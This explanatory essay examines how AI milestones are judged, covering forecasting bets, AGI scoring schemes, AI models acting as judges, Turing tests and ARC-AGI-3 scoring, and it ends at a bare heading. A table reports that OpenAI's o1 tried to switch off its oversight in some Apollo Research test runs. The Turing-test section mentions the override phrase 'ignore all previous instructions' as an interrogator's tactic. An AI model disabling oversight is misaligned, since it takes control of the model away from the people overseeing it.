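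His main reason was that he had misjudged the tests. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as a difficult set of competition problems, but when he downloaded it, he found many that the calculator website Wolfram Alpha could solve. The earlier best score of 6.9 per cent had made MATH look very hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. Barnett could have found the easier problems by working through a sample before offering the bet, and anyone else drawing up a list of milestones can check its tests the same way.

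The counting rule was also harsher on the pair than it looks. In an invented example, seven milestones each have a 20 per cent chance of happening by the deadline. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, and the chance that exactly one happens is 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶, or 37 per cent. That leaves a 42 per cent chance that two or more happen. If instead all seven happen or none do, because one advance would bring them all, the chance of two or more is 20 per cent.

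| Milestones needed out of seven | Chance if independent | Chance if they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 79% | 20% |
| At least 2 | 42% | 20% |
| At least 3 | 15% | 20% |
| At least 4 | 3% | 20% |
| All 7 | About 0.001% | 20% |

A person can think every event on a list unlikely and still have good reason to expect at least two of them. If seven events are independent and each has about a 23 per cent chance, an even-odds bet that at least two will happen is fair. At 25 per cent each, that bet would win 56 per cent of the time. One of Barnett's readers suggested a new bet with a threshold of three or four events, which would have been much less likely to be met if the events were independent.

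Whether the milestones are correlated matters as much as how many are required. When a few are enough, someone betting that they will happen does better if they are independent, because there are more separate ways to win. When most are required, as in the Marcus–Brundage bet, that person does better if they are correlated. If each of ten tasks has an even chance of success, the chance of eight or more successes is 5 per cent if the tasks are independent and 50 per cent if they all succeed or all fail together. The milestones on Barnett and Besiroglu's list were partly correlated. The same improvements in language models would raise scores on MMLU, MATH and APPS, while the robot and car milestones depended largely on other work.

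One reader took Barnett's concession as confirmation that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett disagreed, because he had always thought there was a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. In two years, his median date for AI scoring very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median for AI radically transforming the human condition was still 2047, down from about 2070. The list of milestones could determine who owed $500, but it was a poor test of the disagreement that had prompted it.

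### When the parts add up to a score

A count of criteria met also treats a system that barely misses a criterion the same as one that comes nowhere near it. Metaculus once considered a yearly benchmark that would rank systems by generality, with new tasks each year so that developers could not prepare for them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0 to 100 per cent. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and divides those abilities into ten parts worth 10 points each.

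Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten parts on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16 and formed the ten parts from the rest.

| Part, each worth 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
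|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, and a system can reach 100 only by getting full marks on every part. The weighted averaging therefore matters only below 100, where people use the score to measure progress. It matters a great deal if they start to treat a slightly lower score as good enough, because a model could score 95 with only half marks for storing long-term memories. Adam Khoja, a co-author, gave a 50 per cent chance of a model scoring at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet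 Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*.

A system could score 90 without being able to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, compare the result to amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights, since a system earns as many points for speed as for the ability to retain anything new. Changing the weights would have a modest effect. GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 52 if storing memories counted double, and rise to 60 if speed did not count. The larger problem is that a system can make up for completely lacking one ability by being strong in another.

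*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) tries to fix this with other kinds of average. An ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds ten scores and divides by ten. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more. Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published figure, and gets 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. His own measure averages the results over the whole range from arithmetic to harmonic, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

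The geometric mean is 16 rather than zero only because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1 per cent instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39. He also argues that his measure is more realistic because its score of 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales and need not match.

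Strict averages have a drawback too, because they can hide progress. The harmonic mean gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, although GPT-5 did better on seven of the ten parts. A simpler remedy is to keep the ordinary average and add a minimum for each part. A stricter Metaculus question about AGI, which Transpolitica also reprints, does this for MMLU by requiring 90 per cent on average and at least 75 per cent on every task. With any minimum above zero, GPT-5 would fail on long-term memory whatever its average, but readers could still see its progress from the average.

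Fixing the ten parts in advance stops anyone from quietly narrowing the list after seeing what a system is good at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes this advantage. It also notes that the weights and the adapted tests are separate choices made for AI, and that the theory's long record with people does not extend to them.

The scores are now old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their figures that November. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed data set, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but two graders may reach different totals. They would probably disagree most about memory, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and external search as workarounds that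 hide a missing ability. If one grader gave a system full marks for keeping notes between sessions and another gave it none, their totals would differ by 10 points.

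## Letting the proposer, a panel or another AI model decide

Whatever rule combines the parts of a milestone, someone has to judge whether each part has been met. The judge is often the person who proposed the milestone or a few people they trust, and lately it may be an AI model asked to review the evidence. Informal judgement like this is quick and covers tasks that no test covers, such as organising a wedding, but hope, fatigue or thin evidence can mislead the judge.

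### The bet on image generators

In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw pictures from written descriptions, but it often muddled the relationships between the things described. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected ordinary progress to fix the problem. A commenter called Vitor thought a fix would take something close to general intelligence, and offered to bet.

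Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, Alexander and his opponent would give five prompts to the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and the writer Gwern would judge any disagreement. They also agreed that robots could replace people in the images, because some models refused to draw humans.

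After three months, Alexander announced that he had won the bet. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives Google's Imagen three prompts out of five, Google's Parti two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion none. To get Imagen to three, he had to accept a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He reasoned that Imagen would have drawn a better farmer if it had not been required to draw a robot. He did not count an eleventh image that would have brought Parti to three as well. He therefore enforced the number of attempts set in the terms but was lenient about what a farmer looks like, which the terms did not specify.

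Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, which supplies human raters to AI developers, had his staff look at Imagen's pictures. Surge first asked raters to guess the prompt behind each image. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail, or a farmer. This method is a good check on wishful thinking, because someone who knows what a picture should contain tends to find it there, but it is also harsh. Nobody mentioned a factory in the cat picture, yet nine of ten raters accepted one of the cat images when they saw the prompts and judged the images directly. The best llama image split them five to five, partly over whether a globe on the animal's rear was a bell. Imagen failed on the other three prompts.

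Alexander withdrew his claim on 8 October 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, a public list of his errors. The table shows how the verdicts changed from then on.

| Prompt, shortened | Imagen, Alexander, Sept 2022 | Imagen, Surge AI, 2022 | DALL-E 3, Surge AI, Jan 2024 | Imagen 3, Alexander, on images from Dec 2024 | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes (9 of 10 images) | Yes | Yes |
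| Child on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | Split | No (0 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes (2 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Woman in a library, raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | No (0 of 10) | No | Yes |
| Astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No (0 of 10) | No | Yes |

The January 2024 ruling surprised forecasters. Alexander says prediction-market users had given a 62 per cent chance that Chen would declare the bet won in 2023, and Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90 per cent. Forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get. Some were furious at the result, but the raters gave specific reasons. In one near miss, the fox floated beside the astronaut instead of being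 held.

A reader then scored Google's next model four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander, looking at what were probably the same images, gave it three because he could see no lipstick on the fox. Three was enough to win, but he could not reach Chen for a ruling and let the bet run to its deadline.

On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole image had a yellow tint, but Alexander needed only three prompts and would have won without that one.

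### What ten attempts per prompt allow

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, objected to the test itself as well as to the early claim. He argued that five prompts are very few and that no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. He preferred Winoground, a set of 1,600 items built on pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants". However, Winoground tests whether a system can match captions to pictures, so it could not have settled a bet about drawing pictures. His point about the ten tries is stronger, and Vitor himself came to think that counting only the best image made the task too easy.

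If a model gets one image in ten right, the chance that all ten images for a prompt are wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 per cent, so the chance that at least one is right is 65.1 per cent. The model wins the bet if it gets at least one correct image for three or more of the five prompts. The chance of that is 10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵, or about 77 per cent.

| Share of images right | At least one hit in ten | Passing three prompts of five | Passing with one image per prompt |
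|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |

Marcus also complained that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best. A model that gets one image in twenty right has a 32 per cent chance of passing, but if four such models are tried, the chance that at least one passes is about 79 per cent. The original terms limited this problem by naming one model and one day, but Alexander gave up that protection when he announced an early win.

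The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally hard, but they were far from equal. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports that 11 of DALL-E 3's 50 images, or 22 per cent, were right. If that rate had applied to every prompt, the model would have had a 99 per cent chance of passing. It failed because nine of the right images were for the cat prompt and the other two were for the farmer. Requiring success on three different prompts therefore made the test harder than the ten tries suggest. Even a score of zero out of ten is less decisive than it looks, since a model that gets a quarter of its images right will still miss ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

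None of this casts doubt on the final result, because 4o did not need the extra tries. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won but not that AI has mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Within minutes, Marcus found a scene that 4o got wrong four times in a row, with five characters including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. Alexander had published a failure himself, on a scene with a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

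Both failures show that 4o had not mastered compositionality, but they are weak evidence that it had memorised the five prompts, because the new scenes were also more complicated. Marcus himself reports that 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which is about as complicated as the scenes in the bet. The bettors could have guarded against memorisation by asking Gwern to write five more prompts of the same difficulty on the day.

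### A list written to motivate people

Alexander and Vitor at least agreed on what would count. Manuel Aráoz, a programmer who keeps a public "road to AGI" list on his website, prefers entries that are fun and inspire research to ones that are precisely defined. The entries range from winning at tic-tac-toe to putting a child to sleep, and he invites readers to email him when someone has met one.

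In November 2026 he ticked eleven more entries. Only three ticks on the whole list are dated 2026, so at least eight of the eleven must have earlier dates, and the batch is not evidence of a burst of progress that year. Some ticks are for much older work, including a robot musician from 2009.

Most ticks come with a year and a system, and some with an event, so other people can check them. Here are five, with what is publicly known about each.

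| Entry | Evidence on the list | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats humans in a drone race | University of Zurich, 2023 | A documented event. The university's system won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, on one indoor course |
| An AI artwork sells for more than $100,000 | A "Chromie Squiggle", 2021 | A documented sale, but of a picture that a fixed set of rules drew, with no machine learning |
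| AI responds empathically to human emotions | A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2023 | A documented result for written answers. Health professionals rated a chatbot's replies to patients' questions as more empathetic than doctors' replies; the patients did not rate them |
| AI recognises human limits and breaks them when convenient | OpenAI's o1 in tests by Apollo Research, 2024 | A documented result, but a rare one. With a strong instruction to pursue a goal, the model tried to switch off its oversight in about 5 per cent of runs |
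| AI discusses strategy with a person and adds value | Claude Opus 5, 2026 | An impression. The list names a model but no conversation, and nobody who benefited |

The artwork milestone is correctly marked as met, but for a different reason. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with a neural network for $432,500, which met the milestone three years before the date on the list. Anyone can make this correction because Aráoz named the picture he had in mind.

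Nobody can correct the strategy entry in the same way, because it names only a product. The other two ticks dated 2026, for discussing philosophy meaningfully and for finishing a long piece of office work with little supervision, also name only a product. All three may well be right. Many people find AI useful for talking through a plan, and one premature tick does little harm in a list meant to encourage researchers. But the number of ticks is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, because an auction record counts the same as a good conversation.

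### Ten forecasts scored with two AI models

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, worded her milestones more carefully. In January 2026 she published ten tasks in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of completing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance for each of the five harder ones. For tasks that would be expensive to test, she planned to rely on the judgment of friends who know the field well.

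She scored them early, as of 13 August. She delegated much of the work to Anthropic's model Fable and OpenAI's model Sol (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Task | Her chance in January | Verdict in August | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Met | Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play |
| Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | 20% | Not met | Agents with specialised software won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and 0 of 21 two levels up |
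| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear | No documented case |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not met | No known case, despite obvious demand |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but close | The best examples were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet | She would not be very surprised to see it by the end of the year |
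| Make a passable two-hour visual novel (a story game with choices) from one paragraph | 80% | Probably met | Games on sale that sellers advertise as almost entirely AI-made |
| Make a text adventure or visual novel as good as ones she admires | 20% | Not met | Both models agreed |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met | Several AI systems had perfect scores |
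| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous, but met "in spirit" | Verified answers to more than a dozen open questions |

The two models disagreed about the birthday party. Fable judged that an AI had probably organised one without anybody documenting it, while Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol but settled on "unclear", because an agent might be able to do it if someone put in more effort and money than a child's party is worth. "Unclear" is more informative than a forced yes or no, because readers can distinguish this case, where the evidence is missing, from the wedding, which she marked "not met" because she thinks AI lacks the ability.

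Fable's first answer was also that AI had already met the four-minute video task. Several companies appear to sell that service. When Cotra asked both models for the best specific examples, they could find only simpler scenes, and the verdict changed. It would be good to ask any judge, human or machine, the same question before accepting a yes.

Fable was more generous in both cases, but two cases are too few to show a habit. The comparison was also uneven, because Sol ran on its fastest setting for part of the conversation after a payment problem. More seriously, one of the milestones was Fable's own Pokémon result, so Fable was helping to judge itself. Agreement between two models also does not count as two independent opinions when both rely on the same web pages. They agreed about the visual novel based on sellers' descriptions, and Cotra suspects that most of those games took far more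 human work than a one-paragraph prompt.

AI models are more useful here for gathering evidence than for deciding whether a milestone was met. They can search for examples of ten different tasks in an afternoon, which few people would do for a newsletter, and a person can then check what they find. Cotra made the final decisions herself, some of them based on impressions. For example, she had no playing times for ten-year-olds when she judged that Fable's 50 hours was not far off.

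### Why "write a paper" was hard to score

The mathematics paper had seemed the easiest milestone to judge. Cotra decided in the summer that AI had clearly passed it, after a run of news about AI proving theorems. When she said so on X, several people replied that the systems could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. She had worded the task as "write a paper", and a journal expects readable exposition as well as a correct result, but in January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

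She could have avoided this by listing two tasks, one for finding a publishable result and one for writing it up without help. Based on her evidence, the first would count as met but the second would not, and she suggests that AI writing may still be too poor by the end of the year. Calling the combined task met "in spirit" reasonably describes what surprised her, but it is too generous a verdict on the published wording, and someone who had bet against her would be right to refuse to pay.

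The game task has a smaller problem of the same kind. The January version requires a win rate comparable to a top player's. The August version compares the AI with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, which is clearer and probably easier. The change made no difference this time because the agents fell well short of both standards, but a judge should always work from the original text.

Cotra concludes that AI is reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she expected, but she does not think this should automatically raise her estimate for more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research. One reason is that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A developer can train a system on thousands of Olympiad problems and check every answer, but there is no large set of graded weddings to train on. Her results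 are consistent with this, since mathematics ran well ahead of her forecasts and logistics did not. However, easily specified tasks are also easier to confirm. The Olympiad scores were public, while a successful birthday party might leave no public trace, so some of the gap between mathematics and logistics may reflect missing evidence rather than a difference in ability.

### Outside judges and ways to change a verdict

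An outside adjudicator helps most when the person making the claim has something to gain. Chen described his company as optimistic about AI and expected future models to succeed, but he still ruled against Alexander. Alexander accepted the ruling even though the bet named Gwern as its judge. When Chen stopped answering messages, it helped that the bettors had a named person to fall back on. The Marcus–Brundage bet does not yet have such a person because its panel is still unnamed.

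Outsiders make mistakes too. A separate team called Sage resolved Cotra's forecasts for 2025, including one about the combined revenue of leading AI companies. Sage put 2024 revenue at about $4.5 billion, but a friend of Cotra's who looked into it thought about $6.4 billion was closer. Cotra had made her forecast by multiplying Sage's figure, so a low starting point would explain part of her error. She could discover this only because Sage had published the figure.

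A judge can also make a verdict easier to revise by saying beforehand what would change it. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades the predictions of a well-known 2024 essay on AI, does this for each of its verdicts. For Cotra's birthday party milestone, a judge might ask for a complete log of an agent that chose the date, sent the invitations and ordered the food within budget, and a list of every time a parent stepped in.

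## Setting the test conditions

The same model can pass a challenge with one prompt or piece of software and fail it with another, so a judge's verdict applies only to the test as it was run. A report that a system "passed" means little to a reader who doesn't know the conditions. The Turing test and the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 show how much the conditions can matter.

### What Turing proposed

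In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing wanted to replace the question "can machines think?" with something people could test. He began with a party game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to identify the woman, while the man tries to pass himself off as her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. He asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in the original game (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, *Who are you?*, 2026).

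Turing's standard has no fixed percentage. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman 30 per cent of the time, a machine taking his place would only have to match that rate. Modern versions usually drop the game with the man and the woman. A machine and a person both try to seem human, and the usual pass mark is 50 per cent, the rate at which an interrogator would choose the machine by guessing.

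Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time when telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast of progress, but others later turned it into a pass mark. He did not specify how long a real test should last or how skilled the interrogator should be, so anyone who runs one has to decide both.

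### The claim for Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges conversed with five chatbots and 25 people, according to The Conversation. A chatbot would pass if judges took it for a human at least 30 per cent of the time. Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced ten of the 30 judges that it was human. Two days later, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a "supercomputer" had passed the test for the first time.

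Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, was among the experts who rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing Test. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* argues that the organisers used Turing's forecast as the pass mark, and that Turing would have wanted much longer conversations before crediting a machine with human-level intelligence. Even by the organisers' standard, Goostman was not the first to pass. In 1972 a chatbot called PARRY convinced 48 per cent of psychiatrists that it was a person with schizophrenia.

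PARRY and Goostman both had characters that excused their failings. If a child writing in a foreign language misunderstands a question or has never heard of something, a judge has little reason to be suspicious. Turing did not forbid such characters, but they make the test much easier because the program no longer has to converse like an educated adult.

The result was also close, as nine of the 30 judges would have been enough. Goostman had convinced 25 per cent of judges in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012, according to the blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*. A program that fools a quarter of judges in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of fooling at least nine out of 30. With five chatbots entered, the chance that one would pass by luck was higher. Even if 30 per cent had been the right mark, 30 judges were too few to show that Goostman had reached it.

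### GPT-4.5 with and without a persona

In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the results of a much better test, later published in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The test consisted of 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

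This three-party design is harder for a machine than a two-party test, in which a judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. In a two-party test, the judge may suspect everyone. Wellyanto and colleagues cite one in which real people passed as human only 66 per cent of the time, so GPT-4's pass rate of 49.7 per cent with its best prompt did not put it level with them. In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two is human, so doubts about one count in favour of the other.

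Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the short one, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied background such as recent news. The longer one added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

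| System | Chosen as the human by Prolific workers | Chosen as the human by undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% (111 of 147) | 69% (74 of 107) |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 65% (90 of 139) | 45% (49 of 108) |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 47% (33 of 70) | 26% (14 of 53) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% (32 of 76) | 28% (18 of 65) |
| ELIZA | 27% (20 of 73) | 18% (11 of 60) |
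| GPT-4o without persona | 25% (18 of 71) | 17% (9 of 54) |

Overall, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of games when it had the persona and in 36 per cent when it did not. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4.5 therefore passed the Turing test only when given a particular set of instructions.

The result also depended on who the judges were. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if judges pick it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50 per cent. By that standard, Llama without a persona passed when Prolific workers were the judges but failed when undergraduates were. The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other strategy, so it is unclear exactly what made them better interrogators.

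A pass of this kind also depends on the number of games. A small study will often miss a real difference, and the system will pass as a result. Llama's 33 successes in 70 games are compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 59 per cent. Jones and Bergen partly addressed this problem by including ELIZA. Interrogators reliably identified it as a machine, which shows that the study could detect a poor imitation.

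GPT-4.5's result does not have this weakness, because interrogators in both groups judged it human at a rate significantly above 50 per cent. But the overall rate of 73 per cent also implies that its conversations differed from the humans', since an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine 73 per cent of the time. The interrogators noticed the differences but misinterpreted them. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned linguistic style, such as a typing error, and the persona prompt encouraged casual writing.

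Small talk was the most common strategy, used in 61 per cent of games. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. A panel that knew these tricks might have recognised GPT-4.5 as an AI more often. The evidence is mixed, though, because interrogators who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate.

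Half of the five-minute conversations contained eight messages or fewer, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 15-minute games. In it, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested GPT-5 and Llama. They report that three systems in all reached at least 50 per cent. The third is presumably GPT-5, since GPT-4o and ELIZA had fallen far short. That would mean interrogators still judged an AI to be human at least half the time when given three times as long. Because GPT-4.5 has been withdrawn, other researchers cannot easily repeat its 73 per cent result.

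### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on much stricter terms in 2002, when they bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor predicted that none would. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

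*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules for a Turing test. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, spending two hours on each interview, for a total of 24 hours. The judges must not know the three people, even by reputation. At the end, each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

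| Condition | Goostman in 2014 | GPT-4.5 with a persona | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five minutes | Five minutes for two conversations at once | Two hours with each candidate |
| Judges | 30 | Undergraduates and paid online workers | Three people whom a committee picks for the task |
| Human comparison | 25 people took part | One person in every game | Three people in every trial |
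| Pass mark | 30% of judges | Not significantly below 50% | Two of three judges, and a rank as high as two of the three people |

The ranking rule is demanding. Even if judges could not tell the candidates apart, the computer would have only a somewhat better than even chance of ranking as high as two of the three people, as would an ordinary person in its place.

Kurzweil and Kapor also planned for disputes. Each of them, or someone he names, sits on the committee that picks the judges, and the two choose a third member. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints one.

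However, the general rules do not say whether the computer must pass one, most or all of the three or more trials in a session. If the computer has an even chance of convincing each judge, independently, it has a 50 per cent chance of convincing at least two of the three judges in any one trial. Over three trials, its chance of doing so at least once is 87.5 per cent, and its chance of doing so every time is 12.5 per cent. The committee will have to settle the pass requirement before the final session, preferably before anyone knows which computer will take part.

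Under another rule, the judges and the people in the test must be humans whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally. That probably sounded like science fiction in 2002, but read literally, the rule might now exclude anyone who uses a chatbot at work. The two men can amend a rule that proves unworkable.

The bet is still open, and the rules provide for a final session in 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. His opinion carries some weight because a genuine pass would have won him the bet. In 2025, forecasters on the page for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave an 85 per cent chance that a computer would pass on the bet's terms before 2030. Their median date for a related question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, was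 May 2029. Forecasters thus expected a pass under strict conditions to come several years after GPT-4.5's success.

### Imitating one particular person

In 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues tried a different way of making the test harder. In their Personal Imitation Game, the machine imitates a specific person, and the interrogator is someone who knows that person. They built a system that drew on ten years of one author's private messages, then recruited 20 of that author's friends and colleagues as interrogators. Each round lasted up to ten minutes.

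When the real author played against the system, interrogators correctly chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the system and a human friend both pretended to be the author, and interrogators chose the system seven times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues rightly treat both as only suggestive. With 20 rounds, interrogators would have to be correct at least 15 times for the result to be significant. Even if they could choose correctly 75 per cent of the time in the long run, a 20-round study would fail to reach significance about 38 per cent of the time.

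One condition made the test less strict. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose the round's prize for asking personal questions unrelated to it. This stopped an interrogator from asking what the author gave them for their birthday, the kind of question a real friend would probably try first if they suspected a fake. The test therefore measured whether the system could copy someone's manner in conversation, and it provides little evidence about whether the system could fool a friend who was free to ask anything.

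### What the ARC-AGI-3 games ask

Conditions matter just as much in tests without a human judge. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of how well AI systems learn new tasks. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

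ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers aimed for games that a person could finish in about 20 minutes. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used for official tests of commercial models, and 55 are private and used for competitions.

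The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the system took compared with people who were seeing the game for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula as (h/a)², capped at 1.15, where h is the human baseline number of actions for the level and a is the number the system took. An unfinished level scores zero.

| Actions compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
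|---|---|
| Half as many | 115% (the maximum) |
| The same number | 100% |
| 26% more | 63% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Ten times as many | 1% |

Because the formula squares the ratio, it heavily penalises trying things at random. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points, although the thinking costs money.

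Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights run from one to six and add up to 21, so a system that finishes only the first three levels with human efficiency scores 6/21, or 29 per cent. Doing unusually well on some levels can make up for slower play on others, but the total for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

Two systems with the same overall score may therefore have played very differently. A score of 63 per cent could come from a system that finished every level with about 26 per cent more actions than people, or from one that matched people on some games and got stuck on others. Readers need both the score and the share of levels completed to tell these cases apart.

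The human baseline also needs care. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A score of 100 per cent therefore means matching the typical successful player, and many people would score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

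### How one model got two scores

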